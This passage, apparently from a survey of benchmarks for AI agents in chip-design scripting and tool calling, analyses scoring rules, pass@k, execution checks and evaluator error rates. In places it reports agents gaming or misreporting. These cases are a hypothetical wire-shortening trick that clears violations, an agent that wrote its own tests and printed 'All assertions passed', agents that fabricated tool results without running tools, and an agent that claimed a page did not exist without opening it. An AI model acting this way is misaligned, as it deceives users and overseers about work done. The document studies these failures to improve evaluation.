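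A design can also meet its target and still be faulty in another way. In PostEDA-Bench's design-rule tasks, an agent succeeds if its layout has no violations. It could achieve this by shortening a wire that is too close to its neighbour, even if the wire then no longer connects anything. Detecting the broken connection would require separately comparing the layout with the circuit.

The choice of targets can change a score considerably. Li and colleagues ran their own agent, with GPT-5-mini as its model, through ten complete flows and published the measurements for each design. By their figures, nine designs meet their timing targets, seven have no design-rule violations, and six do both, so the success rate is 90%, 70% or 60% depending on which conditions are required.

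### All-or-nothing scoring

The script for the aes request has eight calls, from setup to the final report. If a model gets each call right with probability 0.95, and errors are independent of one another, the whole script is right with probability

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

If a script takes eight calls and errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of calls right fails about a third of the tasks. At 99% per call, it completes about 92% of them. A small improvement in per-call accuracy can therefore appear as a large jump in script-level accuracy, especially on long scripts.

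Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a model that misunderstands the wrapper may get several calls wrong in the same script, which concentrates the errors in fewer scripts. With 95% accuracy per call, the accuracy for eight-call scripts can range from 60%, if no script has more than one error, to 95%, if the errors always occur together. The calculation also does not apply to an agent that reads the error messages and repairs its mistakes.

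All-or-nothing scoring is reasonable when each step needs the output of the one before. The `macro_place_channel` script may have seven correct calls out of eight, but it still produces no layout. The drawback is that the score gives no indication of how close a model came. About 92% of the failed scripts in PDAGENT-BENCH were near misses, with the right command but faulty arguments. Li and colleagues' breakdown of GPT-5.5's 52 failures on 90 Innovus tasks gives the same percentage, 48 of 52:

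| Type of failure | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Several lines, right commands, but wrong option names or missing or extra steps | 33 |
| Single command, wrong option | 12 |
| Right command and options, different value or formatting | 3 |
| Wrong command | 4 |

The largest group also includes scripts with missing or extra steps, so faulty arguments are certainly the only problem in just 15 of the 52 failures. Some of the three scripts that failed over values or formatting may actually work. Still, GPT-5.5 chose broadly the right commands in 86 of 90 tasks (96%), while its script-level accuracy was 42%.

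Many of the faulty options are plausible but made up. GPT-5.5 wrote `-report_dir` instead of Innovus's `-outDir`, and `-ignore_routing_blockage` instead of `-no_routing_blkg`. An engineer with the manual could correct such a script in a minute, and giving the model the documentation might prevent the error. A model that chooses the wrong command needs a different kind of help, but both errors score 0.

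### Partial credit

PostEDA-Bench has two measures of partial progress alongside its success rate. The first, for design-rule repairs, is the violation reduction rate:

VRR = max(0, E_initial − E_final) / E_initial × 100%,

where E is the number of violations before and after the agent's work. An agent that reduces ten violations to two gets 80%, although the run counts as a failure. The formula treats all violations alike, even if the last two are the hardest. It also never goes below zero, so an agent that doubles the number of violations gets the same score as one that does nothing.

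Partial credit can change how models rank. On the synthetic repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher success rate than Gemma 4 31B (85.5% against 82.0%), but Gemma removed a larger share of the violations (92.0% against 87.8%).

The second measure, the normalized improvement score (NIS), is for targets such as speed and power. For each quantity, it compares the change the agent achieved with the change from the starting value to the target:

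r = (final − initial) / (target − initial).

Lower values are better for all the quantities. If a quantity starts above its target, its score is r, with a maximum of 1. If it starts within its limit, its score is 1 if it stays there and 1 − r if the agent pushes it over the limit. The NIS is the average of these scores.

Suppose an agent reduces the clock period from 212.2 to 211.1 picoseconds, with a target of 210.0. Then r = −1.1 / −2.2 = 0.5, so the run fails but scores 50%. Suppose the task also has a power limit of 10 milliwatts (an invented figure), and the agent raises the power from 9 to 11. For power, r = 2 / 1 = 2 and the score is 1 − 2 = −1. The NIS is the mean of the two scores, (0.5 − 1) / 2 = −0.25, or −25%.

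The penalty depends heavily on the starting point. If the power had started at 9.9 instead of 9, the same final design would have r = 11 for power, a power score of −10 and an NIS of −475%. When scores are averaged across tasks, one penalty this large can outweigh good results on several others.

A special rule sets the NIS to zero if none of the quantities that missed their targets has improved. This is meant to stop an agent from earning points just by leaving the other quantities alone. But an agent that makes both the clock period and the power worse also gets 0, which is higher than the −25% for the agent that got halfway to its speed target.

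On tasks with several targets, the two ways of scoring can rank agents differently. Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 11.5% and an NIS of 23.7% for GPT-5 in ReAct, a general-purpose agent loop. GPT-5 in an adapted version of ORFS-agent had a lower success rate, 5.0%, but a higher NIS, 50.3%. ReAct is the better choice for someone who needs finished designs, though an engineer who plans to complete the job by hand might prefer ORFS-agent.

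### One attempt or several

Language models usually give different answers to the same request, so a result also depends on how many attempts count. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. With n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random are all failures. A stricter measure, often written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed:

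pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If two of five attempts succeed, pass@1 is 40%, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 70%, and the chance that two attempts both succeed is 1/10 = 10%. A benchmark's score on each measure is the average over all its tasks.

Pass@1 alone does not reveal whether a model is unreliable on every task or reliable on some and hopeless on others. Two invented benchmarks make the difference clear:

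| | Each task succeeds half the time | Half the tasks always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@5 | 97% | 50% |
| All five attempts succeed | 3% | 50% |

GPT-5.5's results on the Innovus scripts in PDAGENT-BENCH resemble the right-hand column. Its pass@1 was 42% and its pass@5 was 51%. If every task had the same 42% chance of success, pass@5 would be about 94%. A model that has not learned an option's name will probably keep producing wrong ones, so more attempts help little. Five attempts helped Xu and colleagues' model much more, raising the share of scripts that fulfilled the request from 19% to 47%.

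The same label can refer to different procedures. For models with an adjustable randomness setting, Li and colleagues calculate pass@1 from a single response with randomness switched off and pass@5 from five responses with it on, so the two scores do not describe quite the same system. For questions with written answers, their pass@1 is the share of points earned on a marking scheme, not a probability of success. GPT-5.5's 80% on basic knowledge, for example, is 724 points out of 900.5.

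Papers also differ in what they count as one attempt. In the ZhuLong paper, Liu and colleagues report a pass@1 of 78.5%, but they allowed the agent up to three complete runs at each task. With a single run, it scored 62.7%. In their later paper on EDA-Scripting-Bench, they average the results of five separate attempts. The agent may run code repeatedly within each attempt but cannot start over.

Pass@5 is a fair measure for a user who can easily test five scripts and keep one that works. For an agent that runs overnight on a design without supervision, the chance that every attempt succeeds is more relevant. An agent with an 80% chance of success per run succeeds five nights in a row about a third of the time.

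## How is a script checked by running the tools?

An execution check runs the generated script in the design software and then tests the result. Liu and colleagues at Changxin do this for all 449 tasks in EDA-Scripting-Bench, using four commercial programs: Empyrean Aether, Cadence Virtuoso, Synopsys Custom WaveView and Cadence Innovus. One of the Innovus tasks is the net count that came out at 1,869 instead of 1,872. Simplified, and with an invented function name, the script and its test look like this:

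```tcl
# written by the agent
proc count_nets {} {
    return [llength [get_db nets -if {.weight == 2 && .use == "signal"}]]
}

# run afterwards by the evaluator
assert {[count_nets] == 1872}
```

An attempt at a task goes as follows:

1. The harness starts an agent with no memory of earlier tasks and gives it a fresh directory, the request, and the name and arguments of the function to write.
2. The agent searches the documentation, tries out code and revises it. Before each tool call, a small program checks that the tool is on the approved list and that the agent stays inside its directory.
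3. The agent hands in its function. If 2,500 seconds pass first, it fails the task.
4. The evaluator runs the function in the target software, without opening a window, and then runs the test code.
5. The attempt passes if no error occurred and every assertion holds.

The group runs the benchmark five times, each time with the tasks in a new order, which gives 2,245 verdicts for each version of the agent.

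Because the request fixes the function's name and arguments, the same test code works for every solution, whichever commands the agent chose. The test code must also be independent of the agent. In one task from the group's earlier ZhuLong paper, Liu and colleagues asked for code that checks a netlist setting with a particular library function. The agent instead wrote its own check in plain Python, along with its own tests, and printed "All assertions passed". The official test used a different configuration, for which the agent's check returned an error message instead of "VALID".

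Some commands don't work without a window. In another ZhuLong task, the agent drew a rectangle with `aeCreateRect`, which needs an open Aether session, instead of `dbCrtRect`, which works directly on the design. The script failed, although it might have worked if an engineer had run it in an open session. To test work in an open session, Liu and colleagues wrote 20 further tasks on unsaved layouts and schematics and connected the agent to the running program. The agent had one attempt at each task and solved 12 in Aether.

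The time limit also affects the verdicts. On the 157 Virtuoso tasks, the agent ran out of time in 73 of 785 attempts, and in 61 of those it solved the same task in another attempt. A longer limit would therefore probably raise the Virtuoso score, but by at most about nine percentage points. A second limit stops any single trial run of code after 150 seconds. In the attempts that ran out of time, about half of the trial runs hit this limit.

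### Comparing the final state

Some general tool-calling benchmarks compare the whole final state with the correct one. In *τ-bench* (2024), the agent does customer service for a shop or an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can read or change the company's database only through tool calls. The score for a task is

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct changes would produce. The second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything the task requires. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated customers, describes the second check as a search for the required text in the agent's messages. Both factors must be 1 for the agent to pass.

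This method accepts different sequences of actions that produce the same result. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp from one order and change the delivery address of another. The agent can handle either order first, repeat a lookup or recover from a failed call, because none of this affects the final database. If the agent also cancels a third order, its final database differs from the expected one and it fails, even if nobody thought to test for that mistake.

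The method works only if each task has a single correct outcome. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents for such conversations, the task writers worded each customer's instructions so that only one outcome would be correct. Chip layout tasks rarely have a single correct outcome. Two good placements of the aes circuit can differ in the position of nearly every gate, so comparing layouts with a reference would reject most correct work. Assertions avoid this problem because they test only selected properties.

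AppWorld is a benchmark with 750 tasks in nine everyday apps. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), its tests check that the agent completed the task and changed nothing else. A layout benchmark could similarly check that every shape outside the edited area is unchanged. This would catch a script that draws the right wire but also deletes a distant one.

In a successor called τ²-bench, the customer can use tools too. Its 114 telecom tasks resemble technical support, where the agent may have to talk a customer through a change that only the customer can make. A final-state check still suits this setting because it doesn't matter who made each change.

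A check of the final state can't detect when an agent reaches the right state by the wrong steps. τ-bench tasks require the customer's confirmation, but an agent that makes the correct change without asking produces the same final database. ToolSandbox, another benchmark in the comparison, also tests for intermediate milestones and forbidden events. In chip design, a milestone could require that any performance measurement come after detailed routing. The EDAid script that measured performance too early would then fail.

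### What has to stay fixed

A second run tests the same thing as the first only if it uses the same software, manufacturing kit, starting design and limits. These conditions can be narrow. Chipyard's *ASAP7 Tutorial*, older documentation for a chip-design framework, gives 15.2 and 18.1 as the limits for the Innovus version and warns that release 1.7 of the asap7 kit has critical problems that prevent its full use in Chipyard's flow. A correct script could fail there just because someone had installed a newer Innovus or a different release of the kit.

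A developer can put exact versions of open-source tools into a container, a package that runs the same way on other computers. Zou (2026) does this for Phoenix-bench, a set of 511 repair tasks from public hardware projects, so that differences in score come from the agents and not from their software installations. Liu and colleagues at Minnesota supply PostEDA-Bench with its input files, prompts, fixed tool setup and evaluation programs. They used commercial tools from Synopsys and Cadence only to create some of the faulty layouts, so nobody needs those tools to run the benchmark.

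Developers usually can't pass on a commercial program in this way. They can publish its version number and settings, but anyone repeating the test needs a licence and the same release.

Saved intermediate results need similar records. In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend that every plan or checkpoint passed between components carry its version, dependencies and tool configuration. Without these, an agent could start placement using a floorplan from an older version of the circuit. Placement may finish normally, and nobody would know that the run had tested a different design.

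The grading program can change as well. *EDA Bench*, a benchmark of 35 circuit-board tasks, keeps every board project that the agents produce. In May 2026 it regraded the saved projects with the current version of its grading program, which made the scores comparable without running the agents again. Regrading is possible only when the agents' output is still available, which is a good reason to publish generated scripts and designs along with the scores.

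Some requests come without a starting design. The *ChatEDA* project page provides training examples, the 50 test tasks, and the wrapper's documentation with its OpenROAD implementation. In Ecosyste.ms's copy of the page, the task link leads to a single text file. The page lists no circuits or test programs, and GitHub classifies all the code in a public copy of the repository as Python, so the repository probably contains no Verilog circuits.

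The EDAid paper's request about "asadsf" can't run as written, because synthesis would have no Verilog to work on. A tester could substitute another circuit, but the verdict may depend on which one, because floorplan settings that work well for a small circuit can leave too little room for the wires in a larger one. Requests about aes don't have this problem because the circuit is public.

Judges can still grade a script for "asadsf" by reading it or by running it on a dummy version of the wrapper that accepts every valid call. Both methods can catch a misplaced argument, but they can't show that the script produces a layout.

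### The cost of running the tools

Execution checks take a lot of time. In EDA-Scripting-Bench, the full agent worked on each task for an average of 550 seconds. At that rate, running the 449 tasks one after another takes about 69 hours, and five passes take about 14 days. The main comparison covers five versions of the agent, for a total of about 69 days of working time. The full agent also read about 636,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per task, or 1.4 billion over the five passes.

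Running tasks in parallel shortens the wait, but each copy of a commercial tool may need its own licence. This is one reason developers may prefer a few hundred short scripts to a few hundred complete flows.

Checks take longer on large designs. In PostEDA-Bench, checking a layout against the factory's design rules takes between 10 seconds and three hours. Liu and colleagues at Minnesota run each task five times, so even one final check per run would take 15 hours per model for the slowest layout. An agent that repairs a layout also needs to repeat the check during the repair. The group limits agents to about eight actions per design-rule task, which saves time but also ends some repairs that might have succeeded with more steps.

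The model itself can be relatively cheap to run. *EDA Bench* estimates that GPT-5.5 cost $38 for all 35 circuit boards at its lowest reasoning setting and $183, or about $5 per board, at its highest.

Licences also limit what developers can share. The tasks in EDA-Scripting-Bench come from vendor documentation that Changxin has no right to redistribute. *EDA Bench* uses only free software and public board designs, but its developers held back 5 of 40 candidate tasks because the original designs' licence terms were too restrictive or unclear.

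Xu and colleagues give similar reasons for not running iScript-Bench's scripts on full designs. Commercial tools are expensive and restricted, and a complete design takes a long time to process. They add that no single design has what every task needs. One task may involve memory blocks and another a particular kind of clock path, so a full check would need many designs.

Instead, they use the two-step check from the previous section. They first run the script on a minimal layout and search for error messages, then use Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge it. The first step is a useful quick filter because it avoids spending hours running the rejected scripts on a full design.

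The second step is a weaker substitute for running the script, because the judge reads the script without seeing what it does to a design. A judge can suspect the extra condition in the net-counting script, but only running it on the design can show that the count misses three nets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not replace full execution, and they plan to build a system that automatically checks the results of running the scripts.

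Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* that many evaluations of chip placement also stop at quick intermediate measurements because the rest of the flow takes so long. These measurements often don't match the speed, power and area of the finished design, so the group's benchmark continues to the end of the flow and measures the final result.

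### What a completed run leaves unproved

A script can pass its assertions in EDA-Scripting-Bench without producing a usable chip, because the benchmark includes neither a design-rule check nor a layout-versus-schematic check. The latter derives a circuit from the shapes in the layout and compares it with the intended one, so it should find any unwanted connection between two wires.

Scripts that don't change the layout, such as one that only counts nets, don't need these checks. For scripts that draw or move shapes, passing both checks as well as the assertions is stronger evidence of correctness than passing the assertions alone.

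*EDA Bench* shows most clearly that a valid file can contain a useless design. Each task asks an agent to rebuild an existing circuit board in KiCad, a free board-design program. The boards range from simple USB connectors to large carriers for computer modules. The grading program first reads the project and runs KiCad's electrical and design-rule checks. It then traces the copper between the external connectors, applies test signals in the circuit simulator ngspice and measures the output. The internal design may differ from the original as long as the board behaves correctly at its connectors.

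Boards can earn partial credit, but serious faults such as short circuits put a ceiling on the score. The overall score gives harder boards up to five times the weight of the easiest ones. The table shows the results from May 2026 for agents with web access. The last column is the plain average over the boards that the grader could read, calculated from the published scores:

| Model and reasoning setting | Readable projects | Overall score | Average per readable board |
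|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 31 of 35 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 35 of 35 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 11 of 35 | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 21 of 35 | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 1 of 35 | 1.1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 0 of 35 | 0% | none |

GPT-5.5 at the medium setting would score 100% if judged only on whether its files were readable, but it scores 2.8% on electrical behaviour. The ranking also changes, because the extra-high setting produced fewer readable projects but better boards. Many boards had the right connectors with plausible labels, but the copper traces from them were missing, led to the wrong pin or stopped halfway. Others lacked the chips they needed to function.

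Scores this low could also come from a grader that rejects everything. The developers checked this by grading the 35 original boards, all of which scored 100%. When they removed each board's working parts, or its external connections if it had no such parts, no board scored above 15%. Renaming the parts on a USB connector board did not change its score. These tests make the low scores credible, but they are weaker evidence of how the grader scores a working board with a very different design from the original.

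Even a perfect score would not mean that a board is ready for production. The simulation uses generic component models, and the developers do not test for overheating, electrical safety or compliance with regulations.

Agents that pass short tests may also fail on a complete flow. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents use commercial tools to turn the circuit description of PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, into a finished layout. The agents had to carry out synthesis, physical design and late corrections to the finished design. The group compared three agent architectures and four language models at two timing targets. It measured the number of stages each agent completed, the quality of the design, and that quality relative to the time and money used.

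Specialist instructions for chip design improved the agents' understanding of individual subtasks, but they still did not complete the whole design flow reliably. A high score on single scripts is therefore weak evidence that an agent can run a flow from start to finish.

Many failures in physical design happened because the agent's commands did not match the tool, especially where a Tcl command depends on the tool's version or the mode it runs in. A benchmark that uses only one version and mode gives repeatable results, but a script that passes it may still fail on an engineer's installation.

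Deng and colleagues also found that agents that made similar progress on the design could differ by a factor of up to 141 in quality relative to the time and money spent. A pass rate alone would not show this difference, so a benchmark of complete flows should report running time and cost alongside the score.

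## How often does the evaluator give the wrong verdict?

An evaluator commits a false failure when it rejects correct work and a false pass when it accepts work that is wrong. To count these errors, someone has to review the agents' runs independently and compare the verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues did this in July 2026 for 496 tasks from four general tool-calling benchmarks. Three experts read the record of each run, from the user's request to the tool output and the final reply, and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. The review took 89 hours of expert time, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts:

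| Benchmark | How it decides | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Program: final database and content of the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model: expected claims in the answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Program: tool calls and final state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model: the whole run | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

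Neither programs nor model judges were consistently more accurate. The group tested only one model on each benchmark, Kimi K2.6 on τ²-Bench and MiniMax M2.7 on the other three, so the evaluators might make more or fewer errors with another model.

### A false failure and a false pass

In the group's example of a false failure, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answers $708. It also makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the expected state. But the evaluator searches the reply for "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer is cancelling, so the agent fails. The search worked correctly, but the expected answer was wrong.

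Vaghasiya and colleagues list this task under τ²-Bench Retail, but it involves flights, which belong to a separate airline set. Either the example has the wrong label or the audit mixed airline tasks into the retail set. The example still shows how a wrong expected answer produces a false failure, but it is unclear which tasks the 9.8% covers.

In the example of a false pass, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without using the return tool. The agent passes because the database is unchanged, which is the expected result. This case is more debatable. The task's writers may have thought that the agent should not make the return, perhaps because of the shop's rules. The experts judged by the customer's goal, which an agent sometimes has to refuse. Still, checking only the database can't distinguish a justified refusal from giving up.

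Many of BFCL's wrong verdicts came from being too strict. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the evaluator marked 25 as failed, 20 of them because the final state did not match the expected one. Some agents had in fact skipped a required action. In other cases, the states differed only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the request, or the evaluator stopped the run before the agent could correct an earlier mistake.

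Eight of the 11 errors on τ²-Bench were false failures and three were false passes. These partly cancelled out, so the official score was only five tasks (4.5 percentage points) too low, although almost 10% of the verdicts were wrong. The paper doesn't give this split for the other three benchmarks, so readers can't tell from their error rates whether the scores are too high or too low.

### The same test 23 times

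LiveMCPBench scores also vary widely from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same 95 tasks 23 times with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The judge can give different verdicts on the same work for two reasons. First, a language model lists the key points that a good solution to each task should cover, and then a model grades the run against that list. The list is new every time, so the same work can be graded against stricter criteria in one evaluation than in another. Second, the grade can change even when the list does not. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but the software uses them only if the model fails to produce a list. The default judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is also weaker than the one the benchmark's developers recommend.

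However, the agent also started afresh in each of the 23 runs and may have solved different tasks each time. The spread of 18.9 points therefore combines the agent's variation with the judge's. Separating the two would require saving one set of runs and grading it repeatedly.

The observed standard deviation across runs was 5.4 points. It would be about 4.7 points if every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing, and smaller if some tasks nearly always passed and others nearly always failed. The higher observed figure suggests that few tasks have a stable verdict, or that something affected whole runs at once, such as a tool that was temporarily unavailable.

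### Model judges in chip design

For Xu and colleagues, engineers reviewed 100 scripts that had run without an error message and approved 42 of them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, approved 39 of those 42 and none of the 58 that the engineers rejected, so it wrongly failed 7% of the correct scripts. With a sample this small, the real rate of false passes could still be as high as 5%.

This is a good result, but the comparison has gaps. It can't detect correct scripts that failed the earlier check for error messages. If the engineers also judged by reading, they and Gemini could both miss a subtle error, such as the extra condition in the net-counting script, and their verdicts would count as agreement. Gemini was also one of the five models under test, and the paper does not show whether it graded its own scripts as accurately as those of the other models.

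The judge in PDAGENT-BENCH, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a contestant too. Li and colleagues had three senior engineers score the same written answers with the same marking scheme. For the 90 questions on basic knowledge, the leading models scored as follows with one answer per question:

| Model | Judge's score | Engineers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.4% | 78.4% |
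| GPT-5.1 | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 70.1% |

Li and colleagues report that the judge's scores differ from the engineers' by 2 to 6 points. Most of their results fit that range, but the difference for GPT-5-mini is almost 10 points. The judge scored GPT-5-mini practically level with GPT-5.5, while the engineers scored it nearly 8 points lower. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked itself first, while the engineers preferred GPT-5.1. Those margins are under one point, so they are weak evidence of favouritism.

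The engineers scored answers about basic knowledge, causes of problems and tool reports. The paper has no human scores for the 210 script tasks, where a single wrong option decides the verdict. Agreement on essay-like answers is weak evidence about script tasks, so the iScript comparison is more relevant to them.

*MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues) compared its judge, o3-mini, with three human experts on 60 answers from a general tool-use benchmark. The judge matched the experts' majority verdict on 55 of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73. The experts sometimes disagreed with one another too, scoring 0.67 on a similar measure, so the judge agreed with the majority about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. All 60 answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the comparison can't show whether o3-mini judges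 different models' answers by the same standard.

### When the reviewers are wrong too

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows that reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The study rescored 33,583 saved runs by 13 models that used simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The benchmark's reference texts describe the task without giving the answer, and one is just "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An earlier evaluator looked for words from the reference in the agent's reply, so a reply with an invented temperature could pass if it mentioned Mumbai.

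Gurram replaced this word search with a program called a structured validator. A run passes only if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent called the required tools.
2. The calls that ran had the right arguments.
3. Any changes, such as a new calendar entry, are the ones the user asked for.
4. The reply contains the required values, and they agree with the correct tool output.

The program can check the last condition because most simulated tools return the same output for the same arguments. It derives the correct calls from the user's request because the stored call sequences contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks.

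The choice of evaluator changed both the scores and the ranking of models. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with the word search and 5.6% with the validator. o3-mini's score was higher with the validator, at 77.1% compared with 54.3%, though on only 35 runs. For the seven models with full records, the two evaluators gave the same order for 12 of the 21 pairs, which is little better than chance.

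Three people had also labelled 100 of the runs, and all three agreed on 91. The validator could check 85 of the 100 and disagreed with the majority verdict on 18 of those. Gurram compared these 18 with the correct tool output, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the people in none. The other two were unclear. The people had worked from the same uninformative reference texts as the earlier evaluators. In eight of the 18 cases, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

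By a cautious count, such fabricated tool use occurred in none of the runs by GPT-4o and in 42.5% of those by Hermes 3, a small open model. The test program was partly responsible, because when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, the program accepted the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model used no tool. An agent that reports a timing value in prose could pass with a fabricated one if nobody checks that the value came from the tool. Execution checks on generated scripts prevent this because the evaluator runs the script itself.

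A weak evaluator can also hide a real difference between two conditions. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs. In each pair, the agent worked normally in one run, and in the other Gurram changed one argument of its first tool call, for example from London to Manchester. The change raised the share of wrong results from 52.4% to 74.5% according to the validator, but by only 2.5 points according to a majority vote of three model judges. The word search showed a fall of 3.2 points, since a reply about the wrong city can still contain words from the reference.

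The validator also has weaknesses. Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data, and only one person settled the 18 disputes. The reviewers in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues were better placed to judge than Gurram's because they saw the tool calls and output, but the 18.5% also depends on their judgments being correct.

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Let a be the true accuracy of an agent, f the share of its correct runs that the evaluator fails, and p the share of its wrong runs that the evaluator passes. Then

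observed score = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)p.

If an agent's true accuracy is 70%, and the evaluator fails 10% of its correct answers and passes 5% of its incorrect ones, the measured score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5%. The evaluator gets 8.5% of the verdicts wrong, but the score is only 5.5 points too low because the two kinds of error partly offset each other.

The two kinds of error cancel when af = (1 − a)p, which for these rates means a true accuracy of one third. Agents above that accuracy get a score that is too low, and agents below it get one that is too high. An agent with a true accuracy of 5% would score 9.25% with the same evaluator, and more than half of that score would come from false passes. Even a small rate of false passes therefore inflates scores substantially on hard benchmarks, where most scripts fail.

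If f and p are the same for two agents, evaluator errors shrink the gap between their scores but don't change their order. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − p. With f = 10% and p = 5%, agents with true accuracies of 70% and 60% would score 64.5% and 56.0%, so the gap falls from 10 points to 8.5 and is harder to tell from chance. The order would reverse only if f and p added up to more than 100%, which would mean the evaluator was more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one.

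Rankings can change when the evaluator's errors affect agents differently. Suppose an agent with a true accuracy of 70% often uses unusual commands, so the evaluator fails 10% of its correct scripts. A second agent has a true accuracy of 66% but writes scripts that resemble the reference, so the evaluator fails only 2% of its correct ones. If the evaluator also passes 5% of each agent's incorrect scripts, the first agent scores 64.5% and the second 66.4%.

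Gurram's results are an extreme case. If the validator was right, the word search passed at least 61% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's wrong runs and failed at least about 30% of o3-mini's correct ones, so no single correction could fix the ranking.

Where f and p are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true accuracy:

a = (observed score − p) / (1 − f − p).

The evaluator's error rates have to be measured on runs by the agent in question, or at least by similar agents, and the sample has to include both passes and failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Such a sample can reveal only false failures, so it can show only that a score is too low.

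### Attempts at a better evaluator

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a remedy. Programs first check facts such as whether a file exists or a database record has changed. A language model then judges only what programs can't easily check, such as whether a confirmation message is adequate, and it can't overrule a failed check. On 70 tasks with six models, Tool-Veritas's verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it recorded a failure where the experts recorded a pass.

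That is a higher rate than in any of the four audited benchmarks, but the tasks and most of the models were different, so it doesn't prove that the method is better. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this. The tasks were also fairly easy. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. And the remaining errors were uneven:

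| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas, of 70 | Passed by experts, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

MiniMax M3 ties with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the experts' count, and GPT-4o-mini is only two tasks behind them. GPT-4o-mini is eight tasks behind Claude by Tool-Veritas's count. The programmed checks caused at least 17 of the 19 false failures, since the model judge rejected only two runs that had passed the checks. Restricting the judge removes one source of error, but the checks must still accept every correct solution.

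Grading programs can also give wrong verdicts because the tools they rely on are defective. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checks 34 tools in four benchmarks against their descriptions and finds seven defects. In one medical benchmark, the tool reports that it has saved each change but by design saves nothing. The grading program accepts that report as evidence of the change, so the score measures only whether the agent sent the right request. Another defect, in τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, leads the evaluator to reward agents for topping up a suspended phone line. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, so it may seldom affect a real score.

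*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks how the agent reached its answer. Its evaluator is a program that compares the record of the agent's searches with a list of places it should have looked and documents it was allowed to see. In one example, an agent reported that a page did not exist without having tried to open it. Two language models scored its answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval scored it 0.

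The example is weaker evidence against model judges than it seems, because they received only the question and the agent's prose, not the correct answer or the record of searches. The page did exist, so a simple comparison with the correct answer would also have caught the error. Flynt's method is more useful when an agent guesses correctly without checking or uses a document it should not have seen. The same record always gets the same score, but Flynt does not compare the scores with human verdicts, so how often they are right is unknown.

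A test environment with real databases takes a lot of work to build. AppWorld's developers wrote about 100,000 lines of code over 14 months. To avoid this work, *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate the customer and the tools. Another model infers from the conversation what the database would contain, and a judge compares this inferred state with the expected one.

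The paper reports more than 90% agreement between the judge and human experts. Its detailed results show 94.7% agreement on detecting invented information, but only 82.7% on the main question of whether the agent achieved the goal. The paper describes both figures as the share of 50 conversations on which the judge and two experts all agreed, but any share of 50 would be a multiple of 2%. Both figures would fit 150 comparisons, with three pairs of raters for each conversation, so they may be averages over pairs.

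Chuang and colleagues also repeated the test with different models as judge and simulators. Scores moved by up to 12 points, but the order of the five agents stayed the same. An inferred state may therefore be good enough for a rough ranking in customer service, though not for a precise score. It is a poor fit for chip layout, because a model would have to work out from a script which of thousands of shapes overlap, while the design software can report the overlaps directly.

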